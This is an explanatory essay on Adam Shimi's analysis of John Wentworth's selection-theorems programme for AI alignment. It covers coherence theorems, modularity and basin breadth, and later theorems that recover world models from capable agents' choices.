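# Adam Shimi on what selection theorems can show about agents

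## Selection theorems and the question Shimi asked about them

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kinds of agents that a selection process tends to produce. An agent here is more or less anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a bacterium, a trader or a trained neural network. The process could be natural selection, competition for profit, or machine-learning training, which repeatedly adjusts a system to score better on some measure. Someone who knew which process had produced an agent, and in what sort of environment, could use such a theorem to work out something about the agent before examining it.

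John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, published on 28 September 2021, proposed a search for such results as a programme for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. He published a wish list, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, on 1 October. About 18 October, Adam Shimi published an analysis of the programme in his series *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, which looks at how alignment research justifies its claims. Both men were independent researchers at the time, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grants report listed money for each. Shimi had finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020. He later joined the AI safety company Conjecture, where his three-person epistemology team set out its plans in *Methodological Therapy* (Shimi, Teixeira and Clothiaux).

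### What Wentworth wanted to know about agents

Wentworth came to the subject partly through bacteria, as he explained in the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. If you drop a sugar cube into a tray of E. coli, the cells converge on it. Each cell has sensor molecules on its surface that pick up phosphate groups when they meet sugar and shed them at a regular rate. Another mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to a baseline if the sugar level stays constant, so the number tracks whether sugar is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming while sugar is rising, but when it is falling, the cell stops, tumbles and heads off in a random direction.

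Biologists describe all this as a cell gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their equations contain only chemical quantities and rates of change, with no term for a goal or a model. Wentworth wanted a principled way to get from the equations to the biologists' description. A good test of success, which he gave in the comments under his wish list, is whether a theory explains in what sense an E. coli approximates an ideal decision-maker and a rock does not.

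Wentworth framed the problem as finding an agent's type signature. Programmers use the term for a statement of what a function takes in and returns. Wentworth's version has three parts. The first is representation, meaning the agent's main components and the mathematical object that stands for each. A goal might be represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a set of beliefs by a probability distribution. The second is interfaces, meaning what each component receives from and passes to the other components and the outside world. The third is embedding, meaning how these abstract parts relate to the proteins, neurons or network weights that physically make up the agent.

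Wentworth illustrated the wish list with a compact example from the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. A stands for the agent's possible actions and B for the outcomes. A model of the world is then a function A → B, which takes an action and returns what would happen. The agent takes such a model and returns an action, so its signature is (A → B) → A. This distinguishes an agent that consults a model from one that reacts blindly. But it doesn't specify what sort of things the actions and outcomes are, and it has no embedding, since low-level physics contains no obvious component corresponding to A → B. Wentworth still expected that this form would accurately summarize some parts of the world.

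*Selection Theorems* defines a selection theorem as any result about which type signatures selection will favour "in some broad class of environments". The definition is deliberately loose. A theorem can describe a property of the best solutions to a problem, or of most good solutions, without mentioning selection, and leave it to a further argument to show that selection finds them. It also does not have to determine the whole type signature. Most theorems assume part of it, often implicitly, and derive another part. Wentworth expected progress to come from accumulating many such partial results, perhaps with a few fundamental theorems at the end.

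Wentworth named three uses for selection theorems. The first was to learn about human values. Researchers who hope to infer what people want from their behaviour need more assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. He thought some of the standard assumptions, including the utility function, were wrong. Natural selection produced humans, so theorems about selection might supply better assumptions. The second use was to learn which design features are likely to work in agents that engineers build on purpose. The third was to understand agents that arise by accident. Training searches for a system that scores well, and that system may itself pursue a goal nobody chose. Theorems might show when such inner agents arise and what to look for inside a trained network to find them. Wentworth ranked human values first and accidental agents second.

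In the comments on Wentworth's post, Charlie Steiner didn't see why values needed this detour. He expected researchers to pick a way of modelling people by asking directly what they need from the model, such as being able to compare two ratings of the same possible future. Wentworth replied that the system has to fit the description. For example, if a forecast has two separate peaks and an engineer summarises it as a single best estimate with a margin of error, the estimate may fall between the peaks, where outcomes are very unlikely. Wentworth's reply seems right, but it shows only that some descriptions fail, not that a selection theorem would find a good one.

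### An agent that pays to go in a circle

The best-known candidates for selection theorems are coherence theorems. To illustrate the idea behind them, suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units.

| Offer | Agent holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A, price 1 | C | 9 |
| B in exchange for C, price 1 | B | 8 |
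| A in exchange for B, price 1 | A | 7 |

After one full cycle the agent holds exactly what it began with and is 3 units poorer. Each trade looked like an improvement when it came. Nothing in the agent's preferences stops the next cycle either, and after three cycles it has 1 unit left. A set of bets or trades like this, each acceptable to the agent and together certain to leave it worse off, is a Dutch book. (Philosophers often call the version with circular preferences a money pump.)

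An agent that refused all three offers would have kept A and all 10 units. Its strategy dominates the trader's, which means it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Wentworth uses "non-dominated" as a synonym for what economists call "Pareto optimal". A strategy is non-dominated if no available alternative does better in one case without doing worse in another.

No utility function can describe the circular trader. If u is the number assigned to each good, its preferences require u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together give u(A) > u(A). A coherence theorem generalises from here. Its usual statement is that any agent whose strategy no other strategy dominates acts as if it maximised expected utility, so that among its available actions it picks the one with the highest value of

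Σ P(s) × u(outcome of the action in s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world and P(s) is the probability the agent gives to each. The little cycle above proves much less than this, since it rules out only one sort of inconsistency. Indeed *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem establishes the general statement.

The words "as if" matter for the type signature. The representation consists of a utility function and a probability distribution. Its inputs are observations, which update the distribution by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, and its outputs are actions. But the embedding is only behavioural equivalence. The agent interacts with the world through bets, and its choices among them match those of a maximiser, but it need not contain an explicit utility function. Jesse Clifton and a co-author make a similar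 point about Dutch books and related arguments in general, which they think concern whether an agent's behaviour can be modelled in a certain way.

Turning this into a claim about selection requires one more premise, that the selection process removes agents with dominated strategies. Evolution plausibly selects against organisms that waste resources, so the organisms it favours, including humans, should look like expected-utility maximisers. Wentworth thought this was the right kind of argument but that its conclusion was false of humans, and he blamed the theorems' assumptions. The table relies on one of them. Losing 3 units of money leaves the agent worse off only if it wants money for what it buys and takes no pleasure in the trading itself. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made the point more generally under Wentworth's post, saying that coherence arguments need some added assumption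 of this kind before they imply anything about an agent's goals.

A second hidden assumption is that the agent has no internal state affecting its preferences. Wentworth found that this assumption fails for financial markets, which are about as hard to extract free money from as anything known. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and after trading with outsiders they hold 150 of each. The rate at which the market will now exchange one stock for the other depends on which traders gained wealth along the way. If the wealth went to traders who favour Apple, the rate may be two Google shares for each Apple share. If the market reached the same holdings by another route, the rate may be one for one. A single utility function over holdings would give the same rate in both cases, so the market has no such function even though it is hard to exploit.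 Wentworth proposed that it is better described as a committee of maximisers, each with its own utility function.

His companion post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, includes a result that concerns selection more directly. The Kelly criterion applies to gamblers who make a long run of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth on each. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve, with probability 1, the highest long-run rate of growth. On a coin that lands heads six times in ten and pays even money, they stake a fifth of their wealth each time. A gambler who stakes everything has higher expected wealth but will eventually go broke. The theorem identifies which gamblers will still be around and rich, though, as Wentworth notes, it gives no philosophical reason to care about log wealth. The same post covers Wentworth's own Gooder Regulator theorem. Under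 this theorem, a system that must perform well on a sufficiently varied range of tasks, while storing as little as possible, will store the equivalent of a Bayesian probability distribution over the states of whatever it regulates.

### Research as a pattern of steps

In the wish list, Wentworth named the internal structure of evolved agents as the most interesting open problem, and none of this had yet resolved it. He wanted to know whether such agents contain separate modules for a world model, goals and search, or whether these functions are spread across the whole system. His posts recommended a research approach more than they reported results, which made them suitable material for Shimi.

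Shimi calls the way a piece of research produces knowledge its epistemic strategy. If a paper is like a program that produces knowledge, the strategy is the underlying algorithm or, more abstractly, the design pattern. In software engineering, a design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem that engineers write down with advice on when it suits and when it causes trouble. Shimi gives a familiar example from natural science, in which scientists look at the data, find an explanation that fits, derive a prediction from it, and check the prediction against the world.

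Stating this pattern is useful, obvious as it sounds, because a critic can then challenge each step. The data may be unrepresentative, a rival explanation may fit them equally well, the prediction may not follow, or the explanation may have been almost certain to pass the check. Shimi wanted the same for selection theorems, whose proofs and applications also have steps that can go wrong. Wentworth had already described the approach, but he also wanted to fill in technical detail and persuade others to join in, which Shimi did not need to do. Shimi kept Wentworth's word "agent" but remarked that the strategy doesn't depend on it. In a later review of Wentworth's post, the commenter DragonGod went further and wanted to replace the word with "artifact", arguing that systems such as raw language models are plainly products of selection but do not much resemble agents.

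Shimi's interest in patterns fits a view about method that he later argued for in *No one size fit all epistemic strategy*. He credits Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend with insights into science, but faults all three for not considering that a strategy that works in one field might fail in another.

### Why alignment could not simply borrow from science

Alignment was Shimi's leading case. He opens the series by asking the reader to imagine curing a disease that has not appeared yet, with no patients to examine, no samples to study and no way to test a drug. He thought alignment was in much the same position in 2021, because the systems its researchers worried about, with abilities at or beyond the human level, did not exist.

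Shimi describes science as essentially modelling, predicting and testing. The tests can be very indirect. Astronomers infer black holes from the light of matter falling in and from the gravitational waves that merging holes give off, but they can do this only because the black holes already exist. Engineers rely on tinkering. They try the best solution available, see how it fails, and then repair it or start again, which also requires something to try the solution on. An alignment researcher in 2021 could test ideas on existing language models or on toy problems, and many did, but they then had to argue that the results would carry over to a different and much more capable system. No experiment could check that argument directly. Shimi added that human-level AI might be dangerous enough to allow only one attempt.

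Shimi claimed that science and engineering are such good tools that people usually don't have to think hard about how they work, but that they lose this reliability in alignment. An earlier draft had ended this part of the argument with the stronger conclusion that they could do nothing for alignment, which he then said was not his point. He made the narrower claim in 2021, and AI has changed a great deal since.

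In Shimi's reading, the theorems Wentworth could point to constrain only what an agent does or can do, not its internal structure. Many different mechanisms could satisfy such a constraint, so a researcher who knows only that a future system will solve a problem has little to study experimentally. A structural constraint, for example that the system must have a separate world model with a particular interface, would let researchers predict more precisely how the system might go wrong and design safety measures around a part they expected to find. The technology itself would still be missing, as Shimi put it, but researchers would know something in advance about how it works.

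Researchers could also start experimenting. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, was available to anyone in 2021, even though the systems it might one day produce were not. If a theorem showed that gradient descent favours a certain internal structure across a broad class of environments, researchers could look for that structure in small networks and test safety measures on the networks that had it. The results would be relevant to later systems to the extent that the same kind of selection had shaped them. Researchers could then argue for applying the results to those systems from a proof with stated assumptions, rather than from a resemblance between the systems, as they had before.

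## How a selection theorem is proved, applied and refuted

Shimi broke a selection theorem down into two hypotheses and a conclusion. The hypotheses are a selection pressure and a class of environments in which it operates. The conclusion is a necessary condition on the behavior, abilities or internal structure of the selected agents, which holds either always or with high probability.

The selection pressure can be a mechanism or a criterion. A selection mechanism is a process, such as natural selection or gradient descent. A selection criterion is an abstract condition that the selected agents meet, such as never accepting a Dutch book. Every mechanism implies a criterion, which is implicit in natural selection but explicit in machine learning, where engineers write down the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. But a criterion can be stated without a mechanism, so anyone who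 relies on a criterion has to explain why something in the world would enforce it. Thomas Kwa drew a similar lesson in a comment under Wentworth's programme post, writing that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection.

Wentworth's definition mentions a "broad class of environments", and Shimi found the wording unfortunate because it obscures that the environments are part of the hypothesis. Levine (2026) gives a helpful example in *Math for AI safety*. If you wire a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room, turning on more cooling whenever the temperature drops. An agent that kept the room comfortable under every such rewiring would need some model of which device does what. But selection that takes place only in ordinary rooms never tests for this, so it can't force the agent to have a model.

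Adding rewired rooms to the class makes it easier to prove that the selected agents have a model. It also makes the theorem harder to apply to a real agent, because one has to show that selection covered all those rooms. Shimi therefore wanted the smallest class of environments for which the result can still be proved.

### Proving behaviour and proving structure

Behavioural constraints limit what an agent does or can do. In a review, DragonGod likened selection theorems to a result in computer science about methods that sort items by comparing pairs. For n items, the number of comparisons these methods need in the worst case grows in proportion to n log n. For example, three items can stand in six orders, but two yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most four cases, so any such method will sometimes need a third. The analogy fits behavioural selection theorems well, because the result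 holds for every such method on any computer, but we can infer very little from it about how a particular method works.

Shimi noticed that researchers tend to prove behavioural results backwards. They start with the behaviour they want to derive and look for a criterion that only agents behaving that way will meet. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Levine uses to illustrate coherence theorems, shows how closely the two can fit. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four conditions:

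- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference unchanged.

If the preferences meet all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

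Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way meets all four conditions. The theorem thus identifies the criterion that goes with maximising expected utility, but leaves open whether evolution or training enforces it. Shimi didn't think this made such theorems trivial. He did see a risk that someone choosing a criterion will build the desired conclusion into it.

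For structural constraints, Shimi expected researchers to work in the opposite order. They start with a mechanism, because the aim is to learn what natural selection or training produces, and then look for a structure it should favour. Almost any mechanism will sometimes find an ad hoc agent that performs well without the structure, so the theorem can only be probabilistic, showing that most or almost all of the favoured agents have it.

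These pairings are only tendencies. Under Wentworth's post, Linda Linsefors described a theorem that starts from a mechanism and ends in behaviour. She and three co-authors studied learning algorithms designed for problems in which only the chosen action matters. They proved results about what these algorithms do in environments where the outcome also depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses. Wentworth accepted this as a selection theorem.

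Shimi listed four ways to argue that selected agents will have some structure, and a way to attack each. He expected researchers to combine them.

| What the researcher shows | How a critic can respond |
|---|---|
| Selection finds agents with the structure more easily | Show that it also easily finds many agents without it |
| Agents with the structure are a majority of those selection favours | Show that they are not a majority |
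| Agents with the structure are easier to sample from the favoured set | Argue that real selection favours a different set, in which agents without the structure are easier to sample |
| A proposed sampling method produces the structure with high probability | Show that real selection has different probabilities, or that one process reaches agents the other cannot |

These arguments can give different results. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 designs solve a task and only 10 of them are modular, meaning that they divide into parts that interact weakly with each other. The majority argument fails because most of the designs are not modular. But if training reaches each modular design from 8% of the possible starting points, it will end at a modular design 80% of the time, so the argument from ease of finding succeeds. A critic could still point out that a safety measure that relies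 on modularity would fail in one training run out of five.

Nobody can yet calculate such probabilities, even in some very clean cases. Networks trained on the multiplication table of a finite group learn algorithms built from the group's irreducible representations, which are its basic algebraic components. The components a network uses vary with its random starting point, and Levine lists deriving their distribution as an open problem.

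### Checking that a theorem applies

To apply a selection theorem, one has to check that the selection really happens and that the environments have the required form and variety. If the theorem specifies a selection mechanism, the first check is whether its description matches the real process. A critic can try to show that the real process differs in a way that greatly changes what it selects. If the theorem specifies a selection criterion, one needs an argument that some real process enforces it.

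Coherence theorems have trouble with the first check. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth gave two conditions for expecting dominated strategies to disappear. The available strategies must include the better one, and the selection process must be able to find it. Levine expects selection to favour utility maximisers because circular preferences cost an agent money. This supports transitivity, but gives much less support to completeness, because an agent that can't compare two goods and keeps whichever it has loses no money. DragonGod counted completeness and unchanging preferences among the unrealistic assumptions of coherence theorems. The dispute over whether any theorem proves the general claim, raised in *There are no coherence theorems*, also belongs at this step.

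Coherence theorems also require the agent to face bets, including one that exploits each possible inconsistency. As Rohin Shah's point implies, they also require something like money that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, and many environments have no obvious resource of this kind. Wentworth thought Alex Turner's theorems might help supply one. Those theorems show that, in certain environments, the best strategies for most goals involve similar power-seeking actions, so power might serve as a common measure where there is no money.

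Another problem, which Wentworth points out in his wish list, is that the theorems cover only outcomes the agent can bet on, while researchers often define utility over whole states of the world. Edouard Harris replied in the comments that you could still model such an agent as betting on those states. Wentworth answered that the probabilities would then have to come from somewhere other than the theorem. For a stock, an observer can use option prices to calculate the probabilities the market implies for each future share price. An E. coli has no such prices, so someone has to decide what counts as a bet for it, and some choices would make the description of it as betting trivially true.

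The assumption that agents have no internal state affecting their preferences is a particular problem for AI. In his revised summary of Wentworth's post, Shah suggested that machine-learning training would probably select for agents that don't waste resources, and that researchers could perhaps represent these agents as utility maximisers. Wentworth pointed out that trained agents, such as those that learn to play games, often have internal state too. Shah then added the condition that the agents have no internal state. Wentworth's alternative, a committee of maximisers, allows for internal state, but he had proved only the version without probabilities and conjectured the rest.

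DragonGod's objection that "agent" is too narrow a class also matters mainly in application. Shimi was right that his strategy doesn't require agency, since a researcher could prove a selection theorem about any product of selection by the same steps. But a particular theorem may still require an agent, as coherence theorems require something that chooses among bets. DragonGod allowed that you can describe any physical system as an agent, but thought that describing a calculator this way doesn't help predict what it will do. If the same is true of a language model trained only to continue text, a critic can reject applying a coherence theorem to the model without disputing the proof.

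### What a structural conclusion means

Even when a theorem passes these checks, someone has to work out what its conclusion means for the real system. Shimi thought most real-world applications of theorems go wrong at this step. He had seen people do this and had done it himself, but he had no method for checking it and left it as an open problem.

The trouble is clearest with structural conclusions. If a theorem implies that an agent has a world model, this may mean only that we can model the agent as having one, or it may mean that the agent explicitly implements one in some part of its machinery that a researcher could find.

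The two readings are easy to confuse, as Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem shows. Wentworth described it as showing that the system's internal structure includes an explicit Bayesian world model, whereas Shimi classed it as behavioural, because it requires only that the system can retain all the relevant information. Suppose a sensor has four possible outputs, which imply chances of rain of 90%, 50%, 50% and 10%. The theorem requires a memory that merges the two outputs with the same implication and keeps the others distinct. A memory holding the labels 1, 2 and 3 meets this requirement as well as one holding the three percentages. The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that the agent has a separate component through which this information passes. It then constrains what that component must distinguish and justifies calling it a model.

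Levine makes a similar distinction about a later theorem that recovers a model of the environment from an agent's choices. The agent's competence implies the model, but the theorem doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents it internally. This matters for the kind of safety work Shimi hoped for, because a researcher who wants to monitor an agent's world model needs some part of the agent to monitor, and a theorem about how we can describe the agent doesn't guarantee that such a part exists.

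### Do broad optima favour modular systems?

Shimi's example of an argument from ease of finding was Wentworth's suggestion that selection favours modular systems because they have broad optima. An optimum is broad if the system still performs well when its parameters change slightly. Natural selection cannot reach an excellent design if every similar design is poor. Similarly, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* explains that gradient descent is more likely to find a solution that a wide region of parameters leads to.

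Wentworth's main reason for linking modularity to breadth was that a module can have many parameters inside but pass only a little information to the rest of the system. Suppose a module has 100 parameters and passes on 3 numbers. For any one input, there are about 97 independent ways to change the parameters without changing those numbers, so there seems to be a lot of room around the solution. (Keeping the numbers right for many inputs would leave fewer.)

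Critics objected that you could count a non-modular network as one large module. By the same count, a network with 200 parameters that outputs 3 numbers has 197 free directions. If it consists of two modules with 100 parameters each, and each module must preserve 3 numbers, there are 97 + 97 = 194 free directions inside the modules. Requiring particular behaviour in two places has, if anything, reduced the number of free directions. Wentworth's argument therefore needs a further step to show that a network has more free directions when split into modules than when left whole.

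Charlie Steiner raised a different doubt, about organisms. He thought modular body plans might have evolved because they let a small mutation make a large but useful change, such as adding a whole body segment. This would be almost the reverse of Wentworth's explanation, which relies on broad optima, where small changes make little difference.

Wentworth also gave a mathematical version of the argument, which contained an error. For a system with two parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a two-by-two matrix called the Hessian. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves when one parameter changes alone, and the off-diagonal entry measures how the two interact. Its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the square of the interaction term. Wentworth observed that the determinant is largest when the interaction is zero, and concluded that the optimum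 is then broadest.

But a larger determinant means a narrower optimum. According to *Hessian and Basin volume*, the volume of the low-loss region is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. If both diagonal entries are 2, an interaction of 0 gives the loss x² + y² and a determinant of 4, while an interaction of 1 gives x² + xy + y² and a determinant of 3. In the second case, raising x and lowering y by the same amount makes the xy term negative, which offsets part of the increase from the squared terms. The low-loss region therefore stretches in that direction and its area grows, so interaction makes the optimum broader in this comparison.

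When a commenter questioned the argument, Wentworth conceded that he had quite plausibly made a sign error and that the whole argument might be exactly wrong. He had been picturing long, narrow peaks as having a low determinant, and he wondered whether the diagonal entries were the wrong things to hold fixed. One possible repair from the discussion was to use the inverse matrix, whose determinant does grow with breadth. But this reverses the conclusion only if the diagonal entries of the inverse are held fixed instead of those of the original matrix.

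| Held fixed | Off-diagonal entry | Determinant of the Hessian | Area where loss is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of the Hessian, at 2 | 0 | 4 | 3.14 |
| Diagonal of the Hessian, at 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.63 |
| Diagonal of the inverse, at 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 3.14 |
| Diagonal of the inverse, at 1/2 | 1/4, in the inverse | 5.33 | 2.72 |

In the upper two rows, changing one parameter by itself incurs the same penalty with and without interaction. In the lower two, each parameter can range from −1 to 1 as long as the other can be adjusted to compensate, and interaction now shrinks the area. The definition of modularity doesn't show which comparison is right for a modular and a non-modular system, so the algebra alone doesn't support either conclusion.

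For neural networks, the determinant is a poor measure. It is usually zero because the loss has no curvature in some directions, and the formula then gives an infinite volume. *Hessian and Basin volume* suggests adding a small positive constant to the curvature in every direction. But second derivatives can also miss real differences in breadth. A reply to *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* showed this with losses such as w⁴ and w⁶. Both have a second derivative of zero at the bottom, but the region where the loss is below 0.0001 is about 0.2 wide for w⁴ and 0.43 wide for w⁶.

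Singular learning theory, which grew out of work by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, handles such cases with the learning coefficient, λ. In simple cases, the volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, so a smaller λ means a larger volume of near-optimal parameters. λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues used this theory to make a more careful argument for modularity in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They asked whether a network can use its free directions together. With the loss x²y², starting from x = y = 0, changing either variable alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The two free directions interfere with each other and provide only one degree of freedom. If two modules don't interact, free directions in one cannot interfere with those in the other, so their degrees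 of freedom add up. If one module feeds into the other, this is guaranteed only for changes that don't alter the values it passes on. The argument partly answers the one-large-module objection, because it gives separation a definite advantage.

However, the argument holds only with all else equal. It keeps the connections between modules fixed, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that changing them might open up other free directions. They also acknowledged that non-modular solutions might greatly outnumber modular ones, or that real networks might have no good modular solutions. In one later set of experiments, reported in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), modular solutions were rare, and networks found them only with a special term added to the training objective.

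Watanabe's theory also may not describe how training actually selects solutions. His results concern Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability and updates it on the data. With enough data, and among solutions that fit equally well, most of the probability goes to those with the smallest λ. In Shimi's terms this is a proposed sampling method, and a critic can ask whether training samples solutions the same way. Levine lists as a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions as the Bayesian theory predicts.

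## What later proofs and experiments found

Since Shimi wrote, several researchers have proved sharper results about world models. Others, some well before 2021, have tested whether selection makes networks modular. The proofs start from a criterion and the experiments from a mechanism, so they face different difficulties with Shimi's checks.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can work out how an environment behaves by questioning any sufficiently capable agent in it. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the true state at each step and never randomises. An agent is sufficiently capable if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ)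 times the best possible for every goal that consists of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences.

The proof relies on goals that make the agent commit itself in advance. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door 100 times, and each push opens it with probability P. Before it starts, the robot presses one button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or another to bet on more than k. If P is 0.3, a competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is low and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 30. An observer who sees only the button presses can infer that P is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. The error in each is at most

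√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. At the longer horizon, the observer can recover the probability to within about 0.02 even from an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent. But the observer can recover nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent is competent only at goals it must achieve on the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever those probabilities are.

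The theorem's requirement that an agent be competent at every goal is demanding. In the experiments, which used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about any of them. The observer's method still worked, with a low average error that fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

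Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped the assumptions that the agent sees the true state and never randomises. For agents that may randomise, the proof needs δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between two incompatible alternatives achieves at least half the best success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also proved the result with fewer goals, much as Shimi wanted the smallest class of environments that would support a proof. For deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

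Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to true states that the agent may never see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. The agent also has no time limit, so after its first choice it can do as well as possible by moving at random. It only has to know which alternative is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also suspects that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

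### Prediction as a choice between two bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes up Wentworth's programme by name and requires low regret only on average over a set of tasks. The agent can randomise and can fail badly at some tasks.

The central calculation is short. Suppose the chance of rain is 75% and an agent has to bet for or against it. Betting on rain wins with probability 0.75 and betting against it with probability 0.25. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, it wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w. Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses, which here is 0.5w/0.75, or two-thirds of w. A regret of 0.05 therefore means that w is 0.075. In general, if the better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, then

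regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

When the margin m is large, an agent with low regret can rarely choose the worse bet. But when m is 0.01, an agent could choose the worse bet every time and have a regret of only about 0.04. Regret is therefore weak evidence about how an agent predicts near coin-flips.

Nayebi applies this to bets like the robot's, averaging over every transition and every k. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k", which gives roughly the value of k at which a perfect agent would switch. The average error in the recovered transition probabilities is then at most

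t/√n + (average regret)/c + O(1/n),

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). Here γ is a cut-off for the margin, which the analyst can choose anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The regret formula limits mistakes on bets with a margin of at least γ. Nayebi assumes the worst about the closer bets, but they are a shrinking share of the total as n grows, and they account for the t/√n. With a cut-off of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, and leaving out the O(1/n) remainder, the bound works out as follows.

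| Attempts (n) | Sampling term, t/√n | Regret term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.092 |

More attempts can't remove the regret term. Whatever cut-off the analyst chooses, c is less than 1, so this term is larger than the average regret. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error shrinks to zero because their agent has to be competent at every goal. An agent with low average regret, by contrast, can still be entirely wrong about a few transitions.

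In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states sum to 1, so they average 0.05. A "model" that set every transition probability to zero would therefore have an average error of 0.05, which is better than the 0.092 in the table. An agent could also keep its average regret below 0.05 by always betting on "at most k" and then moving at random until it has made its attempts, because it would bet wrongly only when k is below the typical number of successes. So an average regret of 0.05 doesn't require an agent to know anything about a 20-state world. The theorem is informative only when the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states, which is a demanding condition in a large environment.

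Even a perfect score on these bets would not reveal whether an agent knows what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Suppose the outcome depends on a hidden coin toss. In one world the agent's action makes no difference, and in another, switching actions reverses the outcome. Each action leads to each outcome half the time in both worlds, so the transition probabilities are the same, but only in the second world would a different action have changed the outcome.

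### Does the agent contain the model?

Richens and colleagues have a fair case for using the word "contain" in their title. Their observer uses only the agent's choices, so the information about the environment must come from the agent. The agent also commits itself before making any attempts, so it can't be learning the odds as it goes. The recovered probabilities are close to the true ones, whereas older theorems about rational choice can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random.

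But a policy can encode this information without any part of the agent making a prediction. For example, the policy could be a table that lists the right first move for every goal. An observer could read down the entries for the door, see where they change from "more than k" to "at most k", and recover the 0.3, even though no entry contains that number. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Shimi left this ambiguity open, and their theorem supports only the weaker reading.

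Whether the weaker reading is enough depends on what a safety researcher wants to do. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model to check an agent's plans, which doesn't require finding anything inside the agent. But their method recovers a model of the real environment, so it can miss an agent's false beliefs. They can adapt it to recover those beliefs by assuming that the agent performs well by the standards of its own model, but this presupposes that the agent has a model.

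Nayebi's results also constrain an agent's memory. Suppose an agent has watched someone put a key in one of two drawers, and both drawers are now shut. The drawers look the same whichever one holds the key, but the two possible histories call for opposite bets, each with a 75% chance of winning. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it must bet the same way, or with the same probabilities, in both cases. Its chances of choosing the worse bet then add up to 1 across the two histories, and its average regret is at least 1/3. An agent with lower regret on this pair must therefore have different memory states for the two histories. Across a whole set of paired histories and tests, with a margin of 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, the memory can merge two histories that need opposite bets in at most 15% of cases.

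This result constrains the agent's internal state, unlike the theorems available to Shimi in 2021, which were purely behavioural. It also applies to imperfect agents and, unlike Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, doesn't assume that the agent stores as little as possible. But it constrains only which histories the agent's memory distinguishes, so an agent that recorded everything it saw and worked out each bet from scratch would satisfy it.

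Even low regret on such bets doesn't reveal the underlying probabilities, since an agent makes the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi addresses this by asking the agent to choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, or a typical error of about 0.15.

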